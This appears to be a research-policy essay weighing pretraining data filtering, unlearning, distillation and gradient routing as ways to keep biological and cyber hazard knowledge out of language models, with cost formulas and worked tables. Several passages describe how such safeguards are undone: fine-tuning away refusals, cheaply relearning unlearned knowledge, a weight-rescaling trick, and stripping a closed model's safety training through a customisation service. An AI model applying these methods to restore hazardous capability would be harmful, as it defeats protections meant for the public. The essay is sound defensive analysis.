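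O'Brien has said that these positive results are hard to reconcile with a negative one from OpenAI. He probably means *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025), which compared the open-weight model gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. The two did about equally well on general tests, but gpt-oss had learned from only about half as much biology text, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well there too. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but added that attackers might not gain quickly from putting the biology text back either.

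OpenAI tested a much weaker change than EleutherAI did. Halving the biology datasets probably left most facts somewhere in the corpus, whereas EleutherAI tried to remove every document on a narrow subject. OpenAI's test is also weak evidence about the filter for weapons-related text that it applied to gpt-oss, because the test measured the effect of halving ordinary biology data.

OpenAI also compared two separately developed models instead of two copies that differ only in their data, so something gpt-oss did better could have cancelled out any advantage o4-mini gained from its extra biology data. OpenAI's tests were harder than EleutherAI's. Some required the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures or explain unexpected results, and a model that reasons well can do part of this from general knowledge. Wallace and colleagues' result is good evidence that thinning out biology text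 does little, but it doesn't show much about the effect of removing hazardous text thoroughly.

In the same study, Wallace and colleagues tested how far a well-funded attacker might get with a lightly filtered model. They assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars and trained gpt-oss further on specialist biology data, with access to a web browser. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at the time. It still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

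### What happens as models grow

All this research uses small models, but a developer wants to know what a filter will do for a model perhaps a thousand times larger. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

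Rathi and Radford's main idea was to filter individual tokens. A harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and models learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the fragment or discard everything around it. Their classifier labels each token, so developers can remove only the fragment. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model doesn't see them.

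Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times as much training computation a filtered model uses as an unfiltered model with the same error in predicting medical text. For their largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens. It grew with model size for both methods. The largest token-filtered models were also about ten times less likely to answer free-form medical questions correctly, and they scored around chance on two medical exams.

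As the slowdown grows, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens, but the filtered model keeps learning. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on a training run, compared with about 3 × 10²² for EleutherAI's. With a slowdown of 30, the filtered model would predict hazardous text as well as an unfiltered model trained with more than 1,000 times EleutherAI's computation. With a slowdown of 7,000, it would match an unfiltered model trained with only four or five times EleutherAI's computation. Both slowdowns would be larger at that scale if the trend continued, but nobody has tested it anywhere near there. This suggests that filtering out whole documents could still leave a frontier model with more hazardous knowledge than any of the small unfiltered models in these studies.

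In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL, measured how much further training it takes to undo the filter. They also used medicine as the subject to remove, in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents with the goal reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They call this suppression. The table shows how many millions of medical tokens it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size.

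| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression became much more effective as models grew, reaching about 20 times the resistance of the document filter alone. The researchers used a weaker suppression setting and a stricter token filter for the largest model, so the last row is not exactly comparable with the others. A popular unlearning method, applied after pretraining, did little better than the document filter at any size. Classifier errors matter more with suppression than with plain filtering, because the model may learn to do badly on a harmless document flagged by mistake, rather than just never seeing it.

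Document filtering alone did not make larger models more resistant to relearning medical knowledge, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. These results are compatible because Rathi and Radford measured how far behind a filtered model is when training ends, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how quickly more medical text lets it catch up. Larger models probably learn more from each new example, so they can close a wider gap with the same amount of text. In the *DETER* experiments, the smallest model needed medical text equal to about 0.006% of its pretraining data to catch up, and the largest needed about 0.0005%.

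One hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of a novel, while EleutherAI's filtered models had not caught up after 300 million. Most of the difference probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a model can improve at that quickly by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. EleutherAI asked factual questions, which a model can answer only if it has learned the facts. Glarou and Jaggi found something similar when they continued the attack on their two largest models. The models with suppression still did worse on medical questions than those with the document filter alone, long after all of them had caught up at predicting medical papers. Answers to questions are a better measure of danger, so EleutherAI's result is more relevant than the novel-length figure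 suggests.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

Filtering training data removes knowledge a model would have memorized, but the model can still use information in its prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a paper about a hazardous subject. Non-experts were expected to find the questions hard without the summary, but the answers were obvious with it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the answer in the prompt. But when the researchers combined further training with the summaries, the safeguards failed in every model they tested.

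In 2025, the researchers thought a model would add little for attackers who could find the right documents, because those attackers could also read them. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, had changed his mind by late 2026. He now says he based his view too heavily on the chatbots of the time and presented the results too favourably. He can write code himself, yet he gets enormous help from Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. Similarly, someone who already has the relevant papers could still gain a great deal from a model that reads them, plans the work and corrects mistakes.

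O'Brien now says filtering is not enough on its own for open-weight models. He worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. His example is Moonshot AI, which said it had filtered the data for a recent Kimi model, though the results on the company's own tests looked weak to him. He wants open-weight developers to invest in models that resist both learning hazardous knowledge and reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He considers building such models an unsolved scientific problem.

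O'Brien's argument rests on experience with coding, and it applies better to hacking than to biology. An agent can write a program, run it and fix the errors on its own. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with unfiltered models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than beginners without them. Models have improved since then, but a person still has to do the laboratory work, and papers in the prompt do not give that person the skill to do it. Still, his point weakens EleutherAI's original claim that data would be the attacker's main difficulty, because putting a summary in a prompt takes far less effort than assembling 300 million tokens for training.

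### Knowledge that the model works out

Critics also argue that a model that reasons well could work out hazardous knowledge without any documents from the user. A filter removes text about weapons but leaves general chemistry, physics and biology, and much hazardous knowledge follows from those. The user's question might not even mention a weapon. Critics conclude that a developer could prevent this only by removing most of science from the training data or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would ruin the model for ordinary use.

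How well filtering works depends partly on how much of the removed knowledge a model can deduce. Some of it follows from general principles in any science textbook, but much of biology has to be learned by experiment, such as which changes make a particular virus spread more easily or why a procedure keeps failing. A model can propose likely answers, but someone has to test them, and a beginner may not notice which ones are wrong. Filtering should therefore protect more against biological weapons than against hacking, where a model can test its own guesses within seconds.

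The experiments described so far can barely test this objection. EleutherAI's models, and the even smaller ones that Rathi, Radford, Glarou and Jaggi trained, had no training in long reasoning. OpenAI's comparison used strong reasoning models, and gpt-oss did as well as o4-mini on biology despite having seen half as much biology data. The critics would predict that result, but the biology data that remained could explain it just as well. A better experiment would train two reasoning models that differ only in the filter, then compare them on questions whose answers follow from general science and on questions that depend on particular experimental findings.

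Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer planning a much stronger reasoning model has reason to lower its estimate of *e* as it raises its estimate of *p*. EleutherAI's results justify a fairly high *e* for a model of modest ability and a user with no special documents. They provide little evidence about a model that can search the web, read what it finds and plan for days.

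## What filtering costs in useful ability

Because running a filter is cheap, most of *C*, the full cost of filtering, is probably useful ability that the model loses. The model loses more when hazardous and useful knowledge appear in the same documents, rest on the same facts or draw on the same skills. If a hazard appeared only in a few manuals that had no other use, a developer could remove it with almost no loss of useful ability.

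Filtering out virology text can reduce a model's useful ability in three ways. The filter may remove legitimate documents by mistake, such as a hospital's hygiene advice that names several dangerous germs. It may also weaken the model in related fields, because a model that has read little about viruses may understand cells and immunity less well. Finally, even a filter that works as intended may leave the model without knowledge that legitimate users need, such as how a virus enters human cells, which a vaccine researcher might ask about. A more accurate filter would make fewer mistakes, but it would not help the vaccine researcher.

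### Biology text

Filters often remove harmless biology texts by mistake because they look like dangerous ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of how to train models on dual-use subjects, argues that keywords cannot separate dangerous from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. EleutherAI's keyword screen probably removed far more harmless documents than hazardous ones, which supports this argument.

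*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposes that security specialists identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, and that developers remove these and related online information from training data. Most of the publications would be in virology, with fewer in synthetic biology and bacteriology. Removing them would leave most of biology in the data, so the loss would mainly affect people who work with viruses. But developers would still have to decide which web pages count as related.

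The best evidence on how filtering affects adjacent fields comes from Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Filtering single tokens worked better than filtering whole documents for filters that removed anywhere from 3% to 50% of the text. In their largest models, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect other sciences or subjects outside science. The damage therefore seems to shrink quickly as subjects get further from the one removed. Since medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons, a weapons filter should harm biology as a whole even less.

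Vaccine research and clinical microbiology, which identifies the germs that make patients ill, are much closer to the hazardous material than most of biology is. Rathi and Radford's experiment cannot show whether a model would keep its abilities in these fields after a weapons filter, because virology and clinical knowledge were among the subjects it was meant to remove. Scores on EleutherAI's general tests barely changed, but those tests cover so many subjects that a large loss in one small field would hardly affect the average. These results suggest that filtering does little harm to the average user, but they provide almost no evidence about its effect on a doctor treating an unusual infection.

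Filtering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced with a placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

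*Mark, Don't Erase* reports an apparently opposite result, that refusals become more precise when a model retains more knowledge of the hazardous subject. The two findings probably differ because the models had to draw different distinctions. A model that has never seen medical words can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar vocabulary, but it needs to know something about viruses to tell a dangerous question about them from a harmless one. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

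A developer that removes virology and then adds refusal training may therefore end up with a model that refuses vaccine researchers and attackers alike. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one, so that the model can learn to treat them differently. This preserves useful knowledge but leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so it offers little protection once a developer publishes the weights.

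### Code and computer security

The UK AI Security Institute names offensive cyber techniques alongside biological threats as topics that developers can filter, but useful and dangerous skills overlap much more in cybersecurity than in biology. To find a security flaw, a model has to read a program, work out how it handles unusual inputs and notice where it doesn't do what the programmer intended. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes more specialised knowledge, such as how a computer arranges data in memory, but people who write operating systems need that too.

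A filter could remove every hacking manual and still leave much of the model's hacking ability in place. To remove more of it, the developer would have to filter out ordinary code or discussions of programming errors, which would make the model a worse programmer. Descriptions of past security flaws also teach people how to avoid them, so a model that had never read any might write less secure software.

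Recent models from Z.ai fit this explanation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. GLM-5.2's cyber ability had therefore at least kept pace with its general ability.

GLM-5.3, its successor, uses the same base model. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training" and describing the result as "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Taken literally, "emergent" means that hacking improved as a by-product of better coding, but the label is weak evidence because Z.ai may have included security tasks in post-training. Either way, the improvement came after pretraining, the stage that a filter on the pretraining corpus controls.

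Experiments that remove cybersecurity text do not necessarily measure the loss of hacking ability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested removing several subjects, including cybersecurity, which they represented with research papers. They measured how well each model predicted such papers. A model could become much worse at predicting them and still find a flaw in a program. The researchers also removed Lisp, a programming language. A developer can easily recognise and delete code in one language, but a model learns to spot errors from code in all languages.

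A filter that worked would deny the same skill to defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who relied on GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also announced a programme that lets open-source maintainers scan their code for bugs with a GLM model.

Those who worry about open models do not think this benefit justifies the risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

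SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In biology, a developer could try to follow this advice by filtering the training data, and most users would probably notice little difference. In cybersecurity, the developer would probably have to withhold the weights or publish a model that is worse at programming.

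### Models of genes and proteins

Filters are easier to design for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how much useful ability filtering removes. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained protein models with and without viral data. In their largest model, filtering made predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins clearly worse but barely changed predictions for other proteins. At the two largest sizes, the filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered ones at predicting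 which parts of a non-viral protein touch when it folds.

Filtering mainly reduced the models' ability to predict mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed their predictions for the influenza family. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so they had more ability to lose there. This would be a loss for HIV researchers, because predicting mutations can help in designing vaccines and drugs. Influenza researchers would lose almost nothing, but the filter would also do almost nothing to prevent misuse involving influenza.

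A narrow filter can have much of the effect of a broad one while removing far less data. For a model with 650 million parameters, leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training sequences, while leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%. The narrow filter still raised the model's error on viral proteins by nearly two-thirds as much as the broad one did. The effect also stayed mostly within the virus families that the researchers removed, so a developer could leave out a few dangerous families with little harm to work on the others.

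Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing families. This restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public, so a legitimate laboratory could recover the ability as cheaply as an attacker. The same result lowers both *C* and the share of the danger that the filter prevents, *e*.

Even when data is this clearly labelled, some useful knowledge overlaps with hazardous knowledge. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would allow, closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations between the filtered and unfiltered models.

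It is harder to judge how much ability Evo 2 lost through data exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues report that further training on the missing viral genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. Scale Labs tested a smaller version of Evo 2 on predicting viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). It found that further training can restore the ability, but it also had no unfiltered copy for comparison, so the finding does not show how much ability the exclusion removed.

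### Putting a number on *C*

A developer that trains small filtered and unfiltered models to test its filter can also use them to measure how much useful ability filtering removes. It should train such pairs at several sizes and check whether the loss grows with size. Roland and colleagues describe a useful measure, the compute ratio, which is the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 0.96 on a given kind of text means that filtering wasted about 4% of the training computation for that text. This measure fits the decision rule, which expresses costs as percentages of the cost of the run.

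Roland and colleagues removed certain topics from a set of children's stories, and the filtered models reached a compute ratio of 0.96 on the remaining stories. In later experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, the loss on retained subjects stayed small as the models grew. But a model can lose serious ability in a small field while its average performance on general text barely changes. More training on the filtered corpus can make up for slow learning, but it may never replace missing knowledge.

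The developer should therefore measure the model's ability in each affected field separately, with questions written by people who work in it. For a biology filter, the fields would include clinical microbiology, immunology and vaccine research. For a cyber filter, they would include debugging and checking code for security flaws. Specialists should also read a random sample of the removed documents and count the harmless ones, to estimate how much of the loss a better classifier could avoid.

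The developer must then decide how much each ability is worth. If *F* is the cost of building and running the filter, *V* the value of the model's ability in a field, and *d* the share of that ability that filtering removes, then

*C* = *F* + the sum of *V* × *d* over all fields

The table gives an example with invented numbers. *F* and *V* are percentages of the cost of the training run.

| Item | Value of the ability (*V*) | Share lost (*d*) | Cost |
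|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the filter | – | – | 0.5% |
| General ability | 300% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Biology other than infectious disease | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Infectious disease research and care | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Total (*C*) | | | 4.1% |

Infectious disease is the least valuable field in this example but accounts for almost half the cost. Under the earlier assumptions that filtering prevents 80% of the problem and repair costs 60% of the run, filtering is worthwhile once the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds about 8.5%. If tests showed that the model lost 80% of its ability in infectious disease instead of 40%, *C* would rise to 6.1%, and filtering would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded about 13%.

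*V* is the hardest number to estimate. It should include benefits to people other than the developer's customers, such as patients who would get a new vaccine, because the decision rule also counts harm to people who never use the model. It should leave out anything users can easily get another way, such as from a specialised model, a restricted database or further training.

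## Retraining or unlearning after an unexpected result

A developer that leaves its corpus unfiltered is betting that the model will stay below the hazard threshold. If tests show otherwise, it has to pay *R*, the cost of repair, and it has four ways to change what the model knows:

- retrain from scratch on a filtered corpus
- go back to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, filter the remaining text and continue
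- apply unlearning to the finished model
- apply unlearning and then distil the result, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned one's predictions.

Retraining on filtered data gives the developer the model it would have had by filtering from the start. Going back to a checkpoint takes less compute but leaves what the model learned before that point in the weights, although later training on clean text may make it harder to recover. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 160 million parameters a fixed amount of target text at different points in a longer stream of other text. The earlier the target text came, the longer the model generally took to relearn it. They also prove, for a very simple model, that later training can weaken the effect of earlier text without erasing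 any of its information.

A developer that goes back to a checkpoint could also add Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps to the rest of the run. In their experiments, models were more resistant to relearning when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start. But their models were never trained on the most strongly medical documents, so the result may not hold for a model that has already learned from the hazardous text.

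### How unlearning works

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which applies the reversed training steps of Glarou and Jaggi's suppression to a finished model. It can also damage useful abilities, because the same weights support them. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models. On one of them, Qwen3.5, gradient ascent cut the score on the biology part of WMDP, the test that EleutherAI also used, from 83.2% to 25.0%, no better than guessing, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 82.4% to 28.1%.

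A variant called gradient difference therefore adds a second goal:

loss = −(error on hazardous text) + *α* × (error on harmless text)

Training lowers the loss, so the model gets worse at hazardous text while staying good at harmless text. The number *α* sets how strongly the method protects useful ability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) dates from 2024, when the researchers who built WMDP introduced both together. The test also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, with about 1,990 and 408 questions according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). RMU works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a token and passes on to the next layer. It chooses one layer and minimises

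loss = ‖*h*(hazardous) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(harmless) − *h*₀(harmless)‖²

Here *h* stands for the current activations, *h*₀ for the activations before unlearning, *u* for a random direction and *c* for a fixed length. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless pattern, leaving the later layers little useful information. The second keeps the activations for harmless text as they were.

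Circuit breaking also changes activations, but without a fixed target. It pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction, and the penalty reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method called MLP Breaking, which applies the same idea to the parts of each layer that researchers believe store facts.

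### Telling removal from suppression

A low test score after unlearning may mean that the knowledge has gone from the weights, or only that the model no longer shows it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell the difference. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't teach a model the date of another, so a model that answers the remaining questions correctly must have had the answers in its weights all along. They measured

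recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the questions held back from retraining.

Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and tuned each method so that general ability fell by no more than 5%. After they retrained the models on only 628 questions, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25%, the model still did well on the dates after retraining.

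As a check, the researchers ran the same retraining on invented birthdays with a model that had never seen them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-back questions right, not far above guessing. They also taught a model the birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Knowledge learned late in training may therefore be easier to remove, though one set of invented facts is weak evidence for that.

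A method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model. The test also needs independent facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into them. It would therefore be harder to check whether a model had unlearned hacking ability than whether it had unlearned facts about viruses.

Xiao and colleagues suggest why the knowledge comes back so easily. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and retraining on related text soon reverses the change, often by more than 90%. They focused unlearning on the less-used directions and combined this with MLP Breaking and an earlier technique based on a similar idea. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Deeb and Roger's test with cybersecurity questions.

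| Model | General knowledge exam | Cyber questions after unlearning | Cyber questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Best combination | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. After retraining, the RMU model had about 90% of the original model's accuracy above guessing, and the model with the best combination had about 20%. This is a large improvement, but the result comes from one fairly small model and one kind of attack. Attackers can also search for better training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it covers could prevent relearning of the WMDP biology material once attackers tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step).

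Jin and colleagues propose moving hazardous knowledge into new parts of a model and then deleting those parts. Their method needs a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They add eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router picks much more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Then they continue training so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. Finally, they delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

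On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The general exam score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material. The biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with their own method. With their method on another model, Intern-S2, the score reached 55.0%.

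The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during this training and then deleted them again. The experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that the model relearned. Someone who downloads the finished model would train it without the experts, so any hazardous knowledge it relearned would stay in the model. The experiment shows that a developer can move hazardous knowledge out of a model and still finish training it, but it doesn't show that the result would withstand an attack.

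### Distilling the model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why it helps to start with new weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they gave both models Korean text, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English model did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned it about as slowly as the English model. This suggests that the third model had picked up the behaviour without the hidden knowledge of Korean that the bilingual model kept.

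A real developer has no clean model to copy, so it would first apply unlearning and then distil the unlearned model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues tried starting the new model from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

In this formula, *α* sets how much of the old weights to destroy, and *β* sets the size of the noise. A larger *α* removes more hidden knowledge, but the damage takes more training to repair. At the strongest settings, the new model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much computation to produce. The developer needed to label only about 0.01% of the training data.

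Those figures come from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. The method did less well when Lee and colleagues tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of what Google had used for pretraining. Even with a mild *α* of 0.25, the score on the general exam fell from 55% to 49%, and the method balanced safety and ability no better than other methods did. With an *α* of 0.6, the model's score never recovered beyond the level of guessing. A company with the original corpus could train for much longer, which Lee and colleagues expect would solve the problem.

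Distillation and retraining both aim for the resistance of a model that never saw the hazardous text, but that resistance may be weaker than it looked. Rosati and colleagues multiplied one set of weights in EleutherAI's filtered model by eight and divided a matching set by eight. The changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before, but it learns differently when trained further. After 293 steps of training on WMDP questions, the rescaled model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling.

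Their conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance against such tricks goes further than this experiment supports. On questions left out of the training, the rescaled model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so some of the gap remained, although three repetitions are too few to measure it well. The attack was also much shorter than EleutherAI's 10,000 steps. Still, an easy trick closed more than half the gap, so a developer should not assume that retraining on filtered data will make its weights safe to publish.

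### The cost of repair for one run

A hypothetical example can show how the repairs compare. It rests on these assumptions:

- Pretraining took four months and 80% of the run's computation. The later stages took one month and the other 20%, and the tests took another month.
- Building a filter or tuning an unlearning method takes two weeks.
- The earlier checkpoint comes from halfway through pretraining.
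- Distillation takes 70% as many training steps as pretraining did. The old model must also run on every batch to supply predictions to imitate, which adds about a third to the cost of each step. The developer then repeats the later stages.
- Unlearning uses 1% of the run's computation.
- Each month of delay costs the developer 5% of the cost of the run in lost sales and position.

The chances that retraining fails follow from the earlier assumption that filtering prevents 80% of the problem in a closed model and 40% in an open one. The other chances of failure are guesses informed by the experiments above.

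| Repair | Computation | Months until new test results | Cost including delay | Chance of failure, closed weights | Chance of failure, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on filtered data | 100% | 6.5 | 132.5% | 20% | 60% |
| Restart from halfway | 60% | 4.5 | 82.5% | 50% | 85% |
| Unlearn | 1% | 1.5 | 8.5% | 30% | 95% |
| Unlearn, then distil | 95% | 6.2 | 126% | 25% | 70% |

Distillation saves little compute here, because running the old model uses up most of what the shorter training saves. It looks much better for the many developers that already plan to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because they can apply unlearning first and get most of the benefit with little extra compute.

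A closed-weight developer should clearly try unlearning first. If it retrains only when unlearning fails, its expected cost is 8.5% + 0.3 × 132.5%, or about 48% of the cost of the run, compared with 132.5% for retraining immediately. For an open-weight developer, the same plan has an expected cost of 8.5% + 0.95 × 132.5%, or about 134%, which is slightly more than retraining immediately. An open-weight developer could instead start retraining, test unlearning in the meantime, and stop retraining if unlearning works.

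The larger danger for an open-weight developer is that unlearning appears to work but only hides the knowledge. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the harm from a dangerous open model is twenty times the cost of the run. A 5% chance that the tests miss the hidden knowledge adds an expected cost equal to that of the whole run, about as much as the computation for retraining.

The delay may matter more than the computation. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, and retraining in this example takes more than six months. Competitors may have released better models by then. Many developers would probably withhold the model and use the filter when training the next one.

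Earlier examples assumed that repair costs 60% as much as the original run. If an open-weight developer has to retrain, repair costs more than twice that. A filter that adds 2% to the cost of the run and prevents 40% of the problem is therefore worthwhile once the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds about 4%, instead of about 8%.

### Why hidden knowledge may be safe enough in a closed model

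People who use a closed model can usually only send it prompts. They can't retrain it as Deeb and Roger did, so knowledge that retraining on 628 questions would bring back may stay hidden from them. Clever prompts can still draw out some of it, as other researchers have shown with RMU. But the developer's classifiers and monitoring can catch many of those attempts, and the developer can repeat the unlearning when it finds a gap. Suppressing the knowledge then only has to make misuse difficult enough for the other safeguards to work.

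This stops being true if the developer lets customers train the model further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's customisation service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. A developer that relies on suppression should therefore switch this service off for the repaired model, or at least screen the training data and test each customised version. Screening for hazardous text would not be enough, because Jin and colleagues' RMU model regained most of its biology score after training on data with the life-science material removed.

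The same finding means that people could restore hazardous knowledge to published weights by accident. A company might download an unlearned model, train it to answer customers' questions and publish the result without knowing that the knowledge had returned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that current unlearning resists further training no better than ordinary safety training does.

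The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If a developer hides the same knowledge in the same way in a large private model and a small public one, attackers could use the public model to learn how to recover that knowledge from the private one.

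## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed later

Unlearning is difficult because pretraining spreads knowledge of a subject across the whole model, and nobody can find all of it afterwards. Jin and colleagues tried to gather hazardous knowledge into new parts of a finished model. A developer can also reserve a small set of weights for each hazardous subject and, from the first step of pretraining, direct what the model learns from text on that subject into those weights. The developer can then test the model and delete those weights if the results are alarming.

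### Gradient routing

After each prediction, the training program works backward from the error to calculate how each weight should change. These changes are called gradients. Normally every weight can change after every batch of text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of the changes, depending on what the text is about.

Researchers added extra neurons to a model, let only those neurons learn from text on the unwanted subject, and deleted them after training. They first tested this method, called routing, on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the total, stood in for hazardous text. When the researchers labelled every such story, filtering those stories out of the training data left the model most resistant to retraining on the subject. When they labelled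 only some, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. This reduces the remaining error, so training changes the other weights less. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number as well.

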